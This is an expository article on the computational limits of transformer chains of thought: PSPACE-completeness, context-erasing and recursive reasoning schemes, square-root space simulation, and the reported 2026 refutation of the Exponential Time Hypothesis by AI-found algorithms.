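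Stockmeyer and Meyer also showed that TQBF remains PSPACE-complete if the part after the quantifiers consists of clauses with three literals. This form differs from 3-SAT only in that some quantifiers are ∀.

### The exact conclusion

If P ≠ PSPACE, then for every polynomial p and every fixed transformer, there are infinitely many quantified formulas that the transformer fails to decide correctly within p(n) decoding steps, where n is the length of the formula.

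If P ≠ PSPACE, a transformer limited to polynomial-length chains must fail on infinitely many TQBF formulas. Suppose it failed on only 500. A programmer could store the correct answers to those 500 in a table, check the table first, and simulate the transformer on every other formula. This would solve TQBF in polynomial time without errors, so P would equal PSPACE. The same argument works for any finite number of failures. Since there are only finitely many formulas of each length, the transformer must fail on arbitrarily long formulas.

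No single formula is hard for every model, because a model that always answers yes is right about every true formula and one that always answers no is right about every false one. So the argument doesn't identify hard inputs, and two models may fail on different ones. The failures may also be rare. The argument guarantees only one wrong answer at some formula lengths, and there may be long ranges of lengths with none.

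The argument also doesn't establish the input length at which a transformer starts to fail on TQBF. A large enough transformer can store all the answers up to any chosen length, so making the model bigger can postpone its first failure but never prevent it. Complexity theorists can sometimes prove limits for specific input lengths, though for much harder problems. Fortnow describes a result by Stockmeyer and Meyer that any circuit deciding which sentences of a certain logical theory of the natural numbers are true needs more than 10^123 gates for inputs of 616 symbols.

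P ≠ PSPACE implies only that the required chain length is superpolynomial, which is much weaker than exponential. Suppose the best algorithm for TQBF took n^(log2 log2 n) steps. This function outgrows every polynomial, so it is consistent with P ≠ PSPACE, but its exponent grows very slowly. The exponent is 3 at n = 256, 4 at n = 65,536, and 5 at about n = 4.3 billion. For formulas of up to 65,536 symbols, the algorithm would take at most n^4 steps, and the lower bound on chain length from the square-root rule would be at most about n^2 tokens. Nobody knows an algorithm nearly this fast, but ruling one out takes a stronger conjecture than P ≠ PSPACE.

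### P ≠ PSPACE compared with P ≠ NP

The same reasoning shows that 3-SAT has no chains of polynomial length if P ≠ NP. A bound that rests on P ≠ PSPACE is safer, because P ≠ NP implies P ≠ PSPACE and nobody has proved the converse. As Bun notes, P = PSPACE would imply P = NP, since NP contains P and lies inside PSPACE.

This leaves three possibilities:

| Case | Polynomial chains for 3-SAT | Polynomial chains for TQBF |
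|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP, and therefore P ≠ PSPACE | impossible | impossible |
| P = NP, but P ≠ PSPACE | possible | impossible |
| P = PSPACE, and therefore P = NP | possible | possible |

TQBF adds a second kind of quantifier to satisfiability, and the middle case depends on how often the two kinds alternate. If P = NP, a fast test could replace the innermost block of quantifiers of the same kind, another could replace the next block, and so on outwards. Each replacement might increase the running time. If each one squared it, ten replacements would turn a running time of n into n^1024, which is still polynomial. Fortnow reports that Meyer and Stockmeyer proved that if P = NP, the problem is in P for every fixed number of blocks. In TQBF, however, the number of blocks can grow with the length of the formula. The exponent could then grow too, so the method no longer gives a polynomial bound.

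A proof of P = NP would remove the bound for 3-SAT and every other NP-complete problem, such as graph colouring, but the bound for TQBF could survive. P ≠ PSPACE is therefore a safer assumption than P ≠ NP, but it covers fewer tasks. Many everyday optimisation problems are no harder than NP, and P ≠ PSPACE alone gives no bound for them.

### PSPACE-complete tasks that people give to language models

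People rarely ask a language model to evaluate quantified formulas, but several tasks that are more familiar are also PSPACE-complete. The measure of input size differs from task to task, and restricted versions are often much easier.

**Planning.** STRIPS is a simple language for planning problems. An instance lists conditions that can be true or false, such as "the door is open", along with the initial state, the goals and a set of operators. Each operator has preconditions, which must hold before the planner can apply it, and postconditions, which hold afterwards. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether any sequence of operators reaches the goals is PSPACE-complete. The problem remains PSPACE-complete even if every operator has at most two preconditions, all positive (requiring a condition to be true), and at most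 two postconditions.

The size of a planning problem is the length of its description, which depends on the number of conditions and operators. The number of possible states is far larger, 2^n for n conditions, and a plan may have to pass through all of them. For example, suppose the conditions are the n digits of a binary counter. Each digit has an operator that changes it from 0 to 1 and resets all lower digits to 0, but only if the lower digits are all 1. The shortest plan for counting from all zeros to all ones then has 2^n − 1 steps, or 1,048,575 for n = 20. A model that has to write out this plan needs over a million actions even if P = PSPACE. Whether a plan exists can be answered in one token, and ruling out polynomial-length chains for that question requires the conjecture that P ≠ PSPACE.

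If operators can only make conditions true and never false, a plan needs at most as many operators as there are conditions, and Bylander shows that the problem is then NP-complete. If each operator has a single postcondition and only positive preconditions, the problem is in P. This covers a slightly modified version of the blocks world, a test in which a planner rearranges stacks of blocks. The planner can put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. However, finding the *shortest* plan in the blocks world, rather than any plan, is NP-hard.

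In the puzzle **Sokoban**, a player in a warehouse pushes boxes onto marked storage cells. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so a box in a corner is stuck. The puzzle's size is the number of cells in the grid. In *Sokoban is PSPACE-complete*, Culberson showed how to build a puzzle that simulates any Turing machine with a tape of limited length. Small arrangements of boxes act as one-way doors and as switches that store the symbols on the tape, and any move that departs from the simulation leaves a box stuck. The puzzle has a solution exactly when the machine accepts, and the number of moves is proportional to the machine's running time plus the length of its input. In *The Nondeterministic Constraint Logic Model of Computation*, Hearn and Demaine later proved that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete even without walls inside the grid.

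*SokoBench* (2026) uses Sokoban to test planning in language models, with the map written as text. The theorem concerns puzzles in which the number of boxes can grow with the grid. With a single box on a 10 × 10 grid, the player and the box have fewer than 10,000 combinations of positions, which a computer can search almost instantly. For any fixed number of boxes, this search takes time polynomial in the size of the grid. Hearn and Demaine found a similar boundary for sliding-block puzzles, which are PSPACE-hard with 1 × 2 blocks but have a simple polynomial-time algorithm with 1 × 1 blocks.

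Programmers use regular expressions to describe patterns in text. For example, `(a|b)*` matches every string of a's and b's, including the empty one, and so does `(a*b*)*`. Stockmeyer and Meyer proved that deciding whether two expressions match exactly the same strings is PSPACE-complete. *RegexPSPACE* (Jin, Hahn and Han, 2025) presents a benchmark that tests language models on this problem and on finding the shortest equivalent expression.

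The size is the combined length of the two expressions, so it depends on their notation. A symbol for "repeat this part twice" can make expressions exponentially shorter. Fortnow notes that with this symbol the equivalence problem becomes complete for exponential memory, a class well beyond PSPACE. The problem is easier for unambiguous expressions, which can match a given string in at most one way. *On the computational complexity of JavaScript regex matching* (2026) cites a polynomial-time algorithm for them. The paper also covers the more common task of checking whether one string matches one expression. This is easy for traditional expressions, but many programming languages add backreferences, which match a repeat of earlier matched text, and lookarounds, which inspect neighbouring text without consuming it. Matching is NP-complete with backreferences and PSPACE-complete with both features.

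Many board games pose the problem of deciding whether the player to move can force a win from a given position. Fortnow explains that such problems tend to be PSPACE-complete if the game lasts a polynomial number of moves and a fast procedure determines the winner, because the game then works like the one played on a quantified formula. Checkers on an N × N board is PSPACE-complete if the rules limit the number of turns to a polynomial in N, and EXPTIME-complete without that limit.

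The problem's size is the number of squares on the board, and it must be able to grow. Ordinary checkers, on an 8 × 8 board, has finitely many positions, so a fixed table could in principle hold the right answer for each one. Limiting how far ahead the player must look also makes the problem easier. In Hex, players take turns filling empty cells, so a game on an N × N board lasts at most N^2 moves, and a generalised version of the game is PSPACE-complete. But checking whether a player can force a win within the next three moves, counting both players' moves, requires examining only about N^6 lines of play.

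## Memory against length: solving PSPACE problems with long chains and short contexts

P ≠ PSPACE is plausible because a machine can reuse memory but not time. It can overwrite the same cell a million times, but each write takes another step. An ordinary chain of thought doesn't reuse memory, since the model keeps every token it writes. Work from 2025 and 2026 shows that if models can discard old text, fairly short contexts are enough for every problem in PSPACE.

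### Depth-first evaluation of a quantified formula

The simple procedure for TQBF tries both values of every variable. This produces a tree with n levels and up to 2^n leaves, each a complete assignment. Depth-first evaluation follows one branch down to its leaf before starting the next.

At a leaf, the machine checks the clauses and passes the result up to the last variable. If that variable has the quantifier ∃ and the result is true, or it has ∀ and the result is false, the machine passes the result up another level without trying the variable's second value. Otherwise, it tries the second value and passes up that result. The second value alone then determines what gets passed up, so the machine never has to store the first result. It only needs a stack with the current value of each variable on the branch.

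For n = 40, this stack takes 40 bits, plus the formula and a few counters. But the tree has up to 2^40 leaves, about 1.1 × 10^12. Stopping early often lets the machine skip some, but in the worst case the first value it tries never settles the result, and it has to visit every leaf. At a million leaves per second, this takes almost 13 days.

### How much memory an ordinary chain represents

Let SPACE(s(n)) be the class of decision problems that a Turing machine solves with O(s(n)) memory cells, not counting the input, which it can read but not overwrite. Besides their bounds on time, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that

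CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n).

The proof uses a machine that reproduces the chain token by token. It stores the tokens generated so far, which takes O(t) cells because the vocabulary is fixed. To find the next token, it runs the transformer in a separate scratch area, which it clears and reuses for each token.

The scratch area can be very small if the machine doesn't store keys and values. Whenever it needs a number from some layer, it recomputes it from the layer below, and so on down to the tokens. Each layer then needs only a few counters and running sums of O(log(n + t)) bits, and the number of layers is fixed. Since log(n + t) is at most log n + t, the total is O(t + log n). The recomputation is very slow, but the bound concerns only memory.

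A chain of t tokens therefore can't compute anything that requires much more than t memory cells. The converse is far from true, because a machine with s cells can run for 2^(O(s)) steps, and an ordinary chain that imitates it contains a token for every step. For the formula with 40 variables, the chain could contain over a trillion tokens, although the evaluation only requires storing the formula, a 40-bit stack and a few counters. All these tokens stay in the context, so a limit on context length also limits running time. With a context of polynomial length, ordinary chains can solve only problems in P.

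### Erasing finished thoughts

*PENCIL* (Yang, Srebro and colleagues, 2025) adds a rule that deletes text. The model learns to write three special markers, the first to open a subproblem, the second to separate the working from the answer, and the third to close the subproblem. As soon as the third marker appears, a simple program deletes the working and all three markers, leaving only the answer after the text that preceded the subproblem.

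Subproblems can be nested, which suits depth-first evaluation. Take the formula ∀x ∃y ((x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y)):

1. The model opens a subproblem for x = true, and inside it another for y = true.
2. Both variables are true, so the second clause fails. The model closes the inner subproblem, and only the answer "false" remains of it.
3. The model opens a subproblem for y = false, which ends in "true".
4. One suitable y is enough, so the model closes the subproblem for x = true with the answer "true". The program deletes both results for y.
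5. The model does the same for x = false.

The context never holds more than the current branch and a few short answers.

Yang and colleagues proved that for every Turing machine there is a fixed transformer that reproduces its output with O(T) generated tokens and a context of at most O(S) tokens, where T is the machine's running time and S its memory. The transformer uses saturated attention and a particular way of numbering positions, and its numerical precision grows logarithmically. PENCIL can therefore solve every problem in PSPACE with contexts of polynomial length.

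In this construction, the model writes one token per machine step, and replaces the record with a summary of the machine's tape, state and head position whenever the record becomes twice as long as the summary would be. If a summary takes 1,000 tokens, the model writes one after every 1,000 steps. It therefore averages two tokens per step, and the context is at most about 3,000 tokens long. Summarizing after every step would take about 1,000 tokens per step.

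Yang and colleagues also trained small transformers (10.6 million parameters) to imitate search algorithms for 3-SAT and for quantified formulas. For quantified formulas with 10 variables, erasing reduced the longest context from 151,661 tokens to 649. All models had a window of 2,048 tokens, and the experimenters cut off anything longer. With nine variables, the model using ordinary chains answered 69% of formulas correctly, the model without a chain 71%, and PENCIL 100%. The models learned from complete records of the search, so the result shows that a small model can carry out the procedure in a short context, but it doesn't show that the model would discover the procedure on its own.

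### Letting old tokens slide out

The simplest way to limit a context is a sliding window, in which the model sees only the last s tokens. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, determined exactly what this allows. Let WINDOW(s(n)) be the class of problems that a transformer of fixed size and precision decides with a window of O(s(n)) tokens and a chain of any length. Then, for every non-decreasing s(n) ≥ n,

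WINDOW(s(n)) = SPACE(s(n)).

With windows of polynomial length, such transformers therefore decide exactly the problems in PSPACE.

One direction is easy because a machine can store the last s tokens, compute the next one using O(s) more cells, and drop the oldest. For the other direction, Li and Wang treat the window as a queue. A Post machine is a computer whose only memory is a queue. At each step it removes the front symbol, looks up its next action in a table, and adds a symbol at the back. A sliding window already works this way, because each new token pushes out the oldest one. The transformer needs only one layer with one attention head, which reads the symbol in the oldest token and the machine's state in the newest. A small network then looks up the next token.

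To imitate a Turing machine, the model stores the tape in the queue as a ring. It has to keep copying the tape, since anything it doesn't copy disappears. A single machine step can require a full turn of the ring, so t steps on a tape of s cells may take about t × s tokens. For 10^12 steps and 1,000 cells, that is 10^15 tokens.

The theorem assumes hard attention. The only parameters that change with the window length are the numbers that encode distances between tokens, and they follow a fixed formula. Li and Wang's later construction keeps the window at s + 1 tokens and takes s^c tokens per machine step, for a small constant c. It stores symbols near the head in short queues and distant ones in longer queues, and seldom moves symbols between queues.

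*Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) extends this to transformers that run their layers L times for each token. The window and the number of tokens both shrink by a factor of L, because the model does part of the computation in its hidden states. But L can't exceed the order of s^c, so the construction still needs at least about t tokens.

### Summaries and fresh starts

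In a summarized chain of thought, the model writes a segment of text, ends it with a summary, and sees only that summary when it starts the next segment. Brösamle and Eckstein proved that softmax transformers with rounded numbers can simulate a Turing machine this way. If the machine runs for t steps and uses s cells (including those for the input), each segment has O(s) tokens and the whole chain has O(t + n) tokens, where n is the input length.

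With summaries, the model can also be smaller, because its number of layers grows with log s instead of log t. For s = 1,000 cells and t = 2^40 steps, log s is about 10 and log t is 40.

Brösamle and Eckstein tested summarized chains on Sudoku, starting a new segment after every 512 tokens of work. They trained a 12-layer model on puzzles that take at most 4,096 tokens to solve. It then solved 99.96% of 10,000 random test puzzles and 92 of the 100 hardest, which each require one million to nine million tokens. They attribute this to the search algorithm, which uses the same amount of memory for easy and hard Sudokus. A model that has learned to handle one segment well can therefore do so thousands of times in a row.

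### Recursive calls

A model can also call itself. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) proposes a system in which the model writes down a subproblem and a fresh copy solves it in an empty context. The original context is kept in external storage until the copy finishes, and only the copy's answer is added to it. Copies can make further calls, so the stored contexts can form a stack.

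The power of this system depends on how deep the stack may get. If the depth is limited to a constant, active contexts of O(S) tokens are enough for every problem in SPACE(S), with O(T) tokens in total, and no more than SPACE(S) is possible. This is the same as with summaries. But with unlimited depth, active contexts of O(S) tokens are enough for every problem that a machine can solve in time 2^(O(S)). Polynomial contexts then cover all of EXPTIME, which probably contains much more than PSPACE. (Both results assume S ≥ n, saturated attention and a precision of O(log S) bits.)

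This is consistent with the equality between window length and memory, because the waiting contexts also take up memory. The stack may become exponentially deep, and the theorem counts only the context on top. TQBF doesn't require such a deep stack, because depth-first evaluation needs only one waiting context per variable, so the total memory remains polynomial.

Deep recursion can also multiply the work. For example, the content of a tape cell after step i depends on that cell and its two neighbours after step i − 1. If the model makes three new calls to work out each cell, 20 machine steps lead to 3^20 calls at the bottom level, or about 3.5 billion. Storing answers for reuse would avoid most of these calls, but Yang and colleagues' basic model doesn't do this.

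One experiment trained three identical small transformers to reproduce a solver's search in Go on a 4 × 4 board. The longest active context was 16,356 tokens for ordinary chains, 595 for PENCIL and 54 for recursive calls. The recursive model reproduced the whole search correctly for 91.8% of positions, against 73.4% for ordinary chains and 71.0% for PENCIL. On searches longer than any in training, accuracy fell to 38.5% for the recursive model, 1.0% for ordinary chains and 5.6% for PENCIL. Short contexts evidently helped, but even the recursive model made a mistake in most of these longer searches.

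The next table compares the constructions for a machine that takes t steps and s ≥ n cells, leaving out constant factors.

| Method | Longest context | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain | n + t | t |
| PENCIL | s | t |
| Sliding window, one queue | s | t × s |
| Sliding window, many queues | s | t × s^c |
| Summarized chain | s | t + n |
| Recursion of constant depth | s | t |
| Recursion of unlimited depth | n + log t | possibly far more than t |

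### Windows that don't grow

In all these theorems, the context grows with the input. Cui, Wei and He (2026) object in *Position* that the theorems therefore describe a family of models rather than a deployed model, whose window has a fixed length N. For a fixed window, the method of managing the context matters much more.

A model with a fixed window of N tokens can read a long input piece by piece and summarize as it goes, but it retains only what fits in the window. This makes it a finite automaton, so it cannot correctly check for every input whether the second half of a string mirrors the first. This has limited practical importance because the automaton can have an enormous number of states. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a window of 256,000 tokens has 10^1,280,000 possible contents.

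Cui and colleagues also consider a system that keeps the whole text in a queue outside the model. At each step the model reads the first N tokens, and the system removes the first one and adds the model's new token to the end. The queue never gets longer than the input, and this system decides exactly the problems in SPACE(n), even when N = 2. Evaluating a quantified formula takes only a constant multiple of the memory needed to store it, so a fixed transformer that reads two tokens at a time could decide TQBF.

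### Simulating time t in about √(t log t) memory

A machine that runs for t steps uses at most O(t) memory cells, and in the 1970s Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant showed that it can be simulated with O(t/log t). *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) proved that O(√(t log t)) cells are enough for every multitape Turing machine. For t = 10^12, ignoring constants, this is about 6 million cells, while t/log t is about 25 billion. The proof turns the computation into a series of trees in which each node's value depends on the values below it, then evaluates them using a method by Cook and Mertz that needs very little memory.

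The theorem implies, without assuming any conjecture, that some problems solvable with O(n) memory need more than n^(2−ε) time, for every ε > 0. The space hierarchy theorem states that machines with sufficiently more memory can solve more problems, so there is a problem that a machine can solve with n cells but not with, say, n^0.99. If some machine solved this problem in time n^1.9, Williams's simulation would solve it with about n^0.95 cells, which is impossible because even n^0.99 cells are too few.

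Williams describes this as a little progress on P versus PSPACE. Proving P ≠ PSPACE requires showing that some problem in PSPACE can't be solved in polynomial time. The square-root simulation is too weak for this because it turns time n^10 into roughly n^5 memory and time n^100 into roughly n^50, so it doesn't fit all of P into any single polynomial amount of memory. If the simulation needed only t^ε cells for every ε > 0, then time n^k would fit into n cells for every k. All of P would lie inside SPACE(n), and P ≠ PSPACE would follow, because SPACE(n^2) contains problems that SPACE(n) doesn't.

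Merrill and Sabharwal wrote in 2023 that a chain of t tokens could not be simulated with less than about t/log t memory without a fundamental advance in complexity theory. Williams's theorem is such an advance, but it doesn't automatically reduce the memory needed to simulate a chain. The known simulation takes about n^2 + t^2 steps, so the theorem gives a memory bound of about n + t, which is no improvement. If a machine could reproduce a chain in close to t steps, about √t memory would be enough.

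### The number of tokens

Williams's theorem and Li and Wang's equality together imply that a transformer can carry out any t-step computation with a window of about √(t log t) tokens, as long as this is at least n. But the simulation saves memory by recomputing values instead of storing them, and the only general upper bound on its running time is exponential in the memory it uses. The shorter window may therefore require a far longer chain.

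If P ≠ PSPACE, none of these methods can solve TQBF with polynomially many tokens. Suppose a model generates t tokens with at most S in its context at once. Even recomputing the whole context for every token takes a machine only about S^2 steps per token, apart from logarithmic factors and the simple work of deleting or storing text. The total is about t × S^2, which is polynomial if t and S are, so the argument against ordinary chains of polynomial length applies here too.

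A shorter context reduces the computation needed for each token. In PENCIL's longest search on quantified formulas with 10 variables, a model writing an ordinary chain of 151,661 tokens must compute attention for about 11.5 billion pairs of tokens. Limiting the context to 649 tokens reduces that to fewer than 100 million. But the model still generates all 151,661 tokens, or about 148 for each of the 2^10 leaves. At the same rate, a full search over 40 variables would take about 1.6 × 10^14 tokens. The context might be only a few thousand tokens long, but at 100 tokens per second the model would write for roughly 50,000 years.

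## The Exponential Time Hypothesis and its refutation in October 2026

If P ≠ NP, solving 3-SAT takes superpolynomial time, but that could still be far less than 2^n. To get an actual growth rate, complexity theorists needed a conjecture about the exponent, and from 1999 until October 2026 most of them used the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH).

### The two conjectures

Exhaustive search tries all 2^n assignments of a formula with n variables. An algorithm can do slightly better by picking a clause with three unassigned variables and trying only the seven settings, out of eight, that make it true. Repeating this takes about 7^(n/3) steps, or 1.913^n. John D. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, mentions a 1985 algorithm by Monien and Speckenmeyer that takes about 1.618^n steps, and later researchers reduced this to roughly 1.307^n.

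As powers of 2, these running times are 2^(0.94n), 2^(0.69n) and 2^(0.39n). Decades of work had reduced the constant in front of n, but the exponent was still proportional to n.

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, building on their work with Francis Zane, conjectured that this would always be true. Let s_k be the infimum of the constants c for which some algorithm solves k-SAT in time 2^(cn).

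- **ETH:** s_3 > 0. There is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn).
- **The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH):** s_k approaches 1 as k grows. For every ε > 0, there is a clause length k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in time 2^((1−ε)n).

ETH would allow a 3-SAT algorithm that takes 1.0001^n steps. SETH would also allow large savings for 3-SAT, as long as the savings disappear as clauses get longer. The savings of known algorithms do shrink this way. For example, one by Paturi, Pudlák and Zane takes about 2^((1−1/k)n) steps, which is 2^(0.67n) for k = 3 but 2^(0.99n) for k = 100.

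ETH and SETH each imply P ≠ NP, so assuming either was riskier than assuming P ≠ NP. Researchers accepted the risk because these conjectures about satisfiability could account for the lack of progress on many other problems. Paturi's lecture slides, *Genesis of ETH and SETH* (2018), list this "explanatory value" for each conjecture. By January 2026, *An Invitation to "Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems"* (2026) could describe SETH as "by now a well-accepted hypothesis".

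### The sparsification lemma

ETH measures time by the number of variables, but a formula can have far more clauses than variables. With 100 variables, there are about 1.3 million different clauses of three literals. This can weaken lower bounds obtained by reduction. For example, Independent Set asks whether a network contains a given number of points, no two of which are connected. The standard reduction from 3-SAT creates three points per clause, so a formula with about n^3 clauses becomes a network with N ≈ 3n^3 points. A lower bound of 2^(cn) for 3-SAT then gives only about 2^(c′N^(1/3)) for Independent Set, for some smaller constant c′. The best algorithms for Independent Set were much slower than that.

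Impagliazzo, Paturi and Zane closed this gap with the sparsification lemma. For every k and every ε > 0, there is a constant C such that an algorithm can replace any k-SAT formula on n variables with at most 2^(εn) formulas on the same variables, each with at most Cn clauses. The original formula is satisfiable exactly when at least one of the new ones is. The algorithm takes about 2^(εn) steps.

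The algorithm looks for groups of literals that many clauses share. Suppose a formula contains the 100 clauses

(x ∨ y ∨ z1), (x ∨ y ∨ z2), ..., (x ∨ y ∨ z100).

If x ∨ y is true, this short clause can replace all 100. If x and y are both false, z1 to z100 must all be true, which settles 102 variables at once. The algorithm produces one new formula for each case and continues with both. The second case can occur only about n/102 times along any line of choices, which helps keep the total number of formulas small.

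A smaller ε means fewer formulas but more clauses in each. In the original proof, C was doubly exponential in k. Calabro, Impagliazzo and Paturi later reduced it to exponential, as one would expect from random formulas. They say the lemma supports the intuition that in the hardest formulas, the number of clauses is roughly proportional to the number of variables.

Suppose ETH holds with constant c, and set ε = c/2. If Independent Set had an algorithm that took time 2^(o(N)), where the exponent grows more slowly than N, we could sparsify a 3-SAT formula and run the algorithm on each of the 2^(cn/2) results. Each network would have at most 3Cn points, so the total time would be 2^(cn/2 + o(n)), which is less than 2^(cn) and would contradict ETH. ETH therefore gave a lower bound for Independent Set with an exponent proportional to N.

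The lemma also links k-SAT for different values of k. With one new variable u, the clause (a ∨ b ∨ c ∨ d) becomes (a ∨ b ∨ u) ∧ (¬u ∨ c ∨ d). Splitting every clause this way in a formula with n^4 clauses could add as many as n^4 variables, but after sparsification it adds only Cn. A 3-SAT algorithm with an arbitrarily small constant in the exponent therefore gives one for 4-SAT, and likewise for k-SAT with any fixed k. So if ETH is false, SETH is false too.

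### The papers of 26 October 2026

Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Anthropic researchers then worked with the model on the presentation. OpenAI's preprint, also the work of an internal model, is dated 17 October and was revised on 25 October. Both papers became public on 26 October. Anthropic describes the two discoveries as independent and concurrent.

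OpenAI's theorem concerns k-SAT for every fixed k. A deterministic algorithm counts the satisfying assignments of a formula with n variables and m clauses in time

(n + m)^(O(1)) · 2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))).

If m is at most a constant multiple of n, the log log n factor disappears. The bound then matches the one Aaronson (2026) gave on his blog, roughly exp(n/√(log n)). Anthropic's algorithm has bounds of the same form, and it also counts solutions. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, because a formula is satisfiable exactly when the count isn't zero.

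To refute ETH, the exponent divided by n has to approach zero. It does, but very slowly. With natural logarithms and the unknown constant in the O set to 1, it falls as follows:

| n | log log n / √(log n) |
|---|---|
| 10^6 | 0.71 |
| 10^100 | 0.36 |
| 10^1,000 | 0.16 |
| 10^10,000 | 0.07 |

Whatever the constant is, the running time eventually falls below 2^(cn) for every c > 0.

### Counting solutions by interpolation

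The main text of OpenAI's paper develops an algorithm with a slightly weaker exponent, n(log log n)^2 / √(log n). Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain it with a small example:

(x1 ∨ x2) ∧ (x2 ∨ x3).

Five of the eight assignments satisfy this formula: all four with x2 true, and the one with x2 false and the other two variables true. We can count them algebraically by writing 1 for true and 0 for false, and turning each clause into an expression that equals 1 if the clause is true and 0 otherwise. For x2 ∨ x3, the expression is 1 − (1 − x2)(1 − x3). The product of all the clauses' expressions is 1 for a satisfying assignment and 0 for any other, so the sum of this product over all assignments is the number of solutions.

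If a formula with 100 variables consisted of two halves with no variables in common, one could count the solutions of each half and multiply the two counts, which would take 2 × 2^50 steps instead of 2^100. Hard formulas don't split like this because their clauses connect variables from all over the formula. OpenAI's algorithm gradually changes the formula, using a number T, until it splits.

In the example, the second clause shares x2 with the first. In the second clause only, we replace x2 with the blend (1 − T)x2 + T·x3. At T = 0, this is the original formula. At T = 1, the second clause contains only x3, so the formula splits into a part with x1 and x2 and a part with x3.

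For other values of T, the clause expression need not be 0 or 1, but we can still compute the sum. Six assignments satisfy the first clause. Three of them have x3 = 1 and contribute 1 each. Two have x2 = 1 and x3 = 0 and contribute 1 − T each. The last, with only x1 true, contributes 0. The sum is

3 + 2(1 − T) = 5 − 2T.

The algorithm must find the value of the sum at T = 0, where the formula doesn't split. At T = 1, it can multiply the counts of the two parts, 3 and 1, to get 3. The sum is a straight line in T with a slope of −2, so its value at T = 0 is 3 + 2 = 5.

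For a large formula, the algorithm works as follows.

1. It arranges for every variable to occur at most three times, using sparsification and copies. If a variable occurs s times, s copies replace it, and the clauses (¬x1 ∨ x2), (¬x2 ∨ x3), ..., (¬xs ∨ x1) force all copies to be equal.
2. It replaces the variables in the clauses with blends that depend on T. The sum is now a polynomial in T of degree at most 3nR, where R is the highest degree of the blends.
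3. At certain values of T, the formula splits into r groups of at most 2n/r variables each. The split isn't quite clean. Clauses may still depend on a few summaries of other groups, such as how many variables in a group are true. The algorithm goes through all combinations of summary values, and for each combination it treats the groups separately.
4. At each of these values of T, it computes the sum and many of its derivatives (the slope, the rate at which the slope changes, and so on).
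5. From this information, it reconstructs the polynomial and evaluates it at T = 0.

The computation needed at each value of T depends on the size of the groups, the number of combinations of summaries, and the number of derivatives. Smaller groups require more summaries, and using fewer values of T requires more derivatives at each. OpenAI's construction uses r ≈ √(log n) / (log log n)^2, about log n / log log n values of T, and blends of degree R ≈ √(log n). Each of these three factors then contributes about n(log log n)^2 / √(log n) to the exponent.

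This version gives a worse bound for formulas with many clauses per variable. Dias and Lima describe a variant that fixes this by replacing the clauses with parity checks, equations that test whether an even number of clauses are false. The stated theorem, with a single factor of log log n, comes from a different method in the paper's Appendix D.

Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted shorter, simpler proofs that yield somewhat slower algorithms. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow recommends starting with O'Donnell's proof. Kintali's proof combines sparsification, a limit on how often variables occur, and interpolation. For every fixed ε > 0, it gives a 3-SAT algorithm that runs in time 2^(εn), multiplied by a polynomial that depends on ε.

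This statement differs slightly from OpenAI's, since there could be a different algorithm for each ε. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) points out that such a family doesn't automatically combine into one subexponential algorithm. The family is still enough to refute ETH, because ETH requires a constant c > 0 that no algorithm can beat.

### Anthropic's recursion

Anthropic's algorithm reduces counting to a network problem that Majdoddin (2026) calls the clique sum in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*. The network has K nodes, and every two of them share a string of bits. Each node has a table that assigns a number to every combination of the strings it shares. The task is to multiply the K table entries for each possible choice of strings and add up the products.

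A 3-SAT formula can be put in this form by dividing its clauses into K groups, one per node. A group's table contains 1 for each setting of its variables that satisfies all its clauses, and 0 for the rest. The shared strings ensure that a variable occurring in several groups has the same value in each. The clique sum is then the number of satisfying assignments.

With three nodes, the problem amounts to multiplying matrices, and researchers have known since the 1960s that well-chosen sums and differences make this faster. Anthropic's algorithm uses cancellation in a related way. The two ends of a string must agree, and the algorithm writes this condition as a sum of terms with plus and minus signs. Each term takes little computation if the nodes are processed in the right order, which differs from term to term. The algorithm then merges groups of nodes and applies the same method to the smaller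 network.

Each level of the recursion squares the number of nodes the method can handle and multiplies the exponent by a constant factor, 1/√2 in Anthropic's best version. Starting from two nodes, L levels give K = 2^(2^L) nodes and reduce the exponent by a factor of √(2^L), which equals √(log2 K). K can grow at most like a power of the formula's size, which is why the running time contains √(log n). The exponent therefore shrinks extremely slowly as K grows, and reducing it by a factor of 32 takes ten levels and 2^1024 nodes.

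The gain is tiny at small sizes. Majdoddin finds that, for four nodes whose shared strings each have N possible values, one level of the construction takes time N^3.93 under the best current bounds for matrix multiplication. Brute force takes N^6, and two standard types of algorithm cannot do better than N^4.

### Verification

Both companies published their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step of a proof. OpenAI's formalised theorem has a slightly weaker bound than the one in its paper. People still have to check that a formal statement expresses the intended theorem, and Stefan Szeider did this one day after the announcement. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, concludes that the Lean statement is correct and that its weaker bound is still subexponential, which is enough to refute ETH.

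In its announcement, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), OpenAI called its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and said it had asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. For ETH, these experts are Ryan Williams and the two people who proposed the hypothesis, Impagliazzo and Paturi. *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) reported on 7 November that they had not yet given their verdict. Fortnow hadn't checked the proof, but wrote two days after the announcement that the hypothesis "is toast".

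In late November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary, self-contained 18-page proof. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes their statement that they used ChatGPT extensively to study the problem, explore constructions and formalise sketches, but that the main ideas behind the constructions are their own. Readers who distrust long machine-written proofs can check this short one instead.

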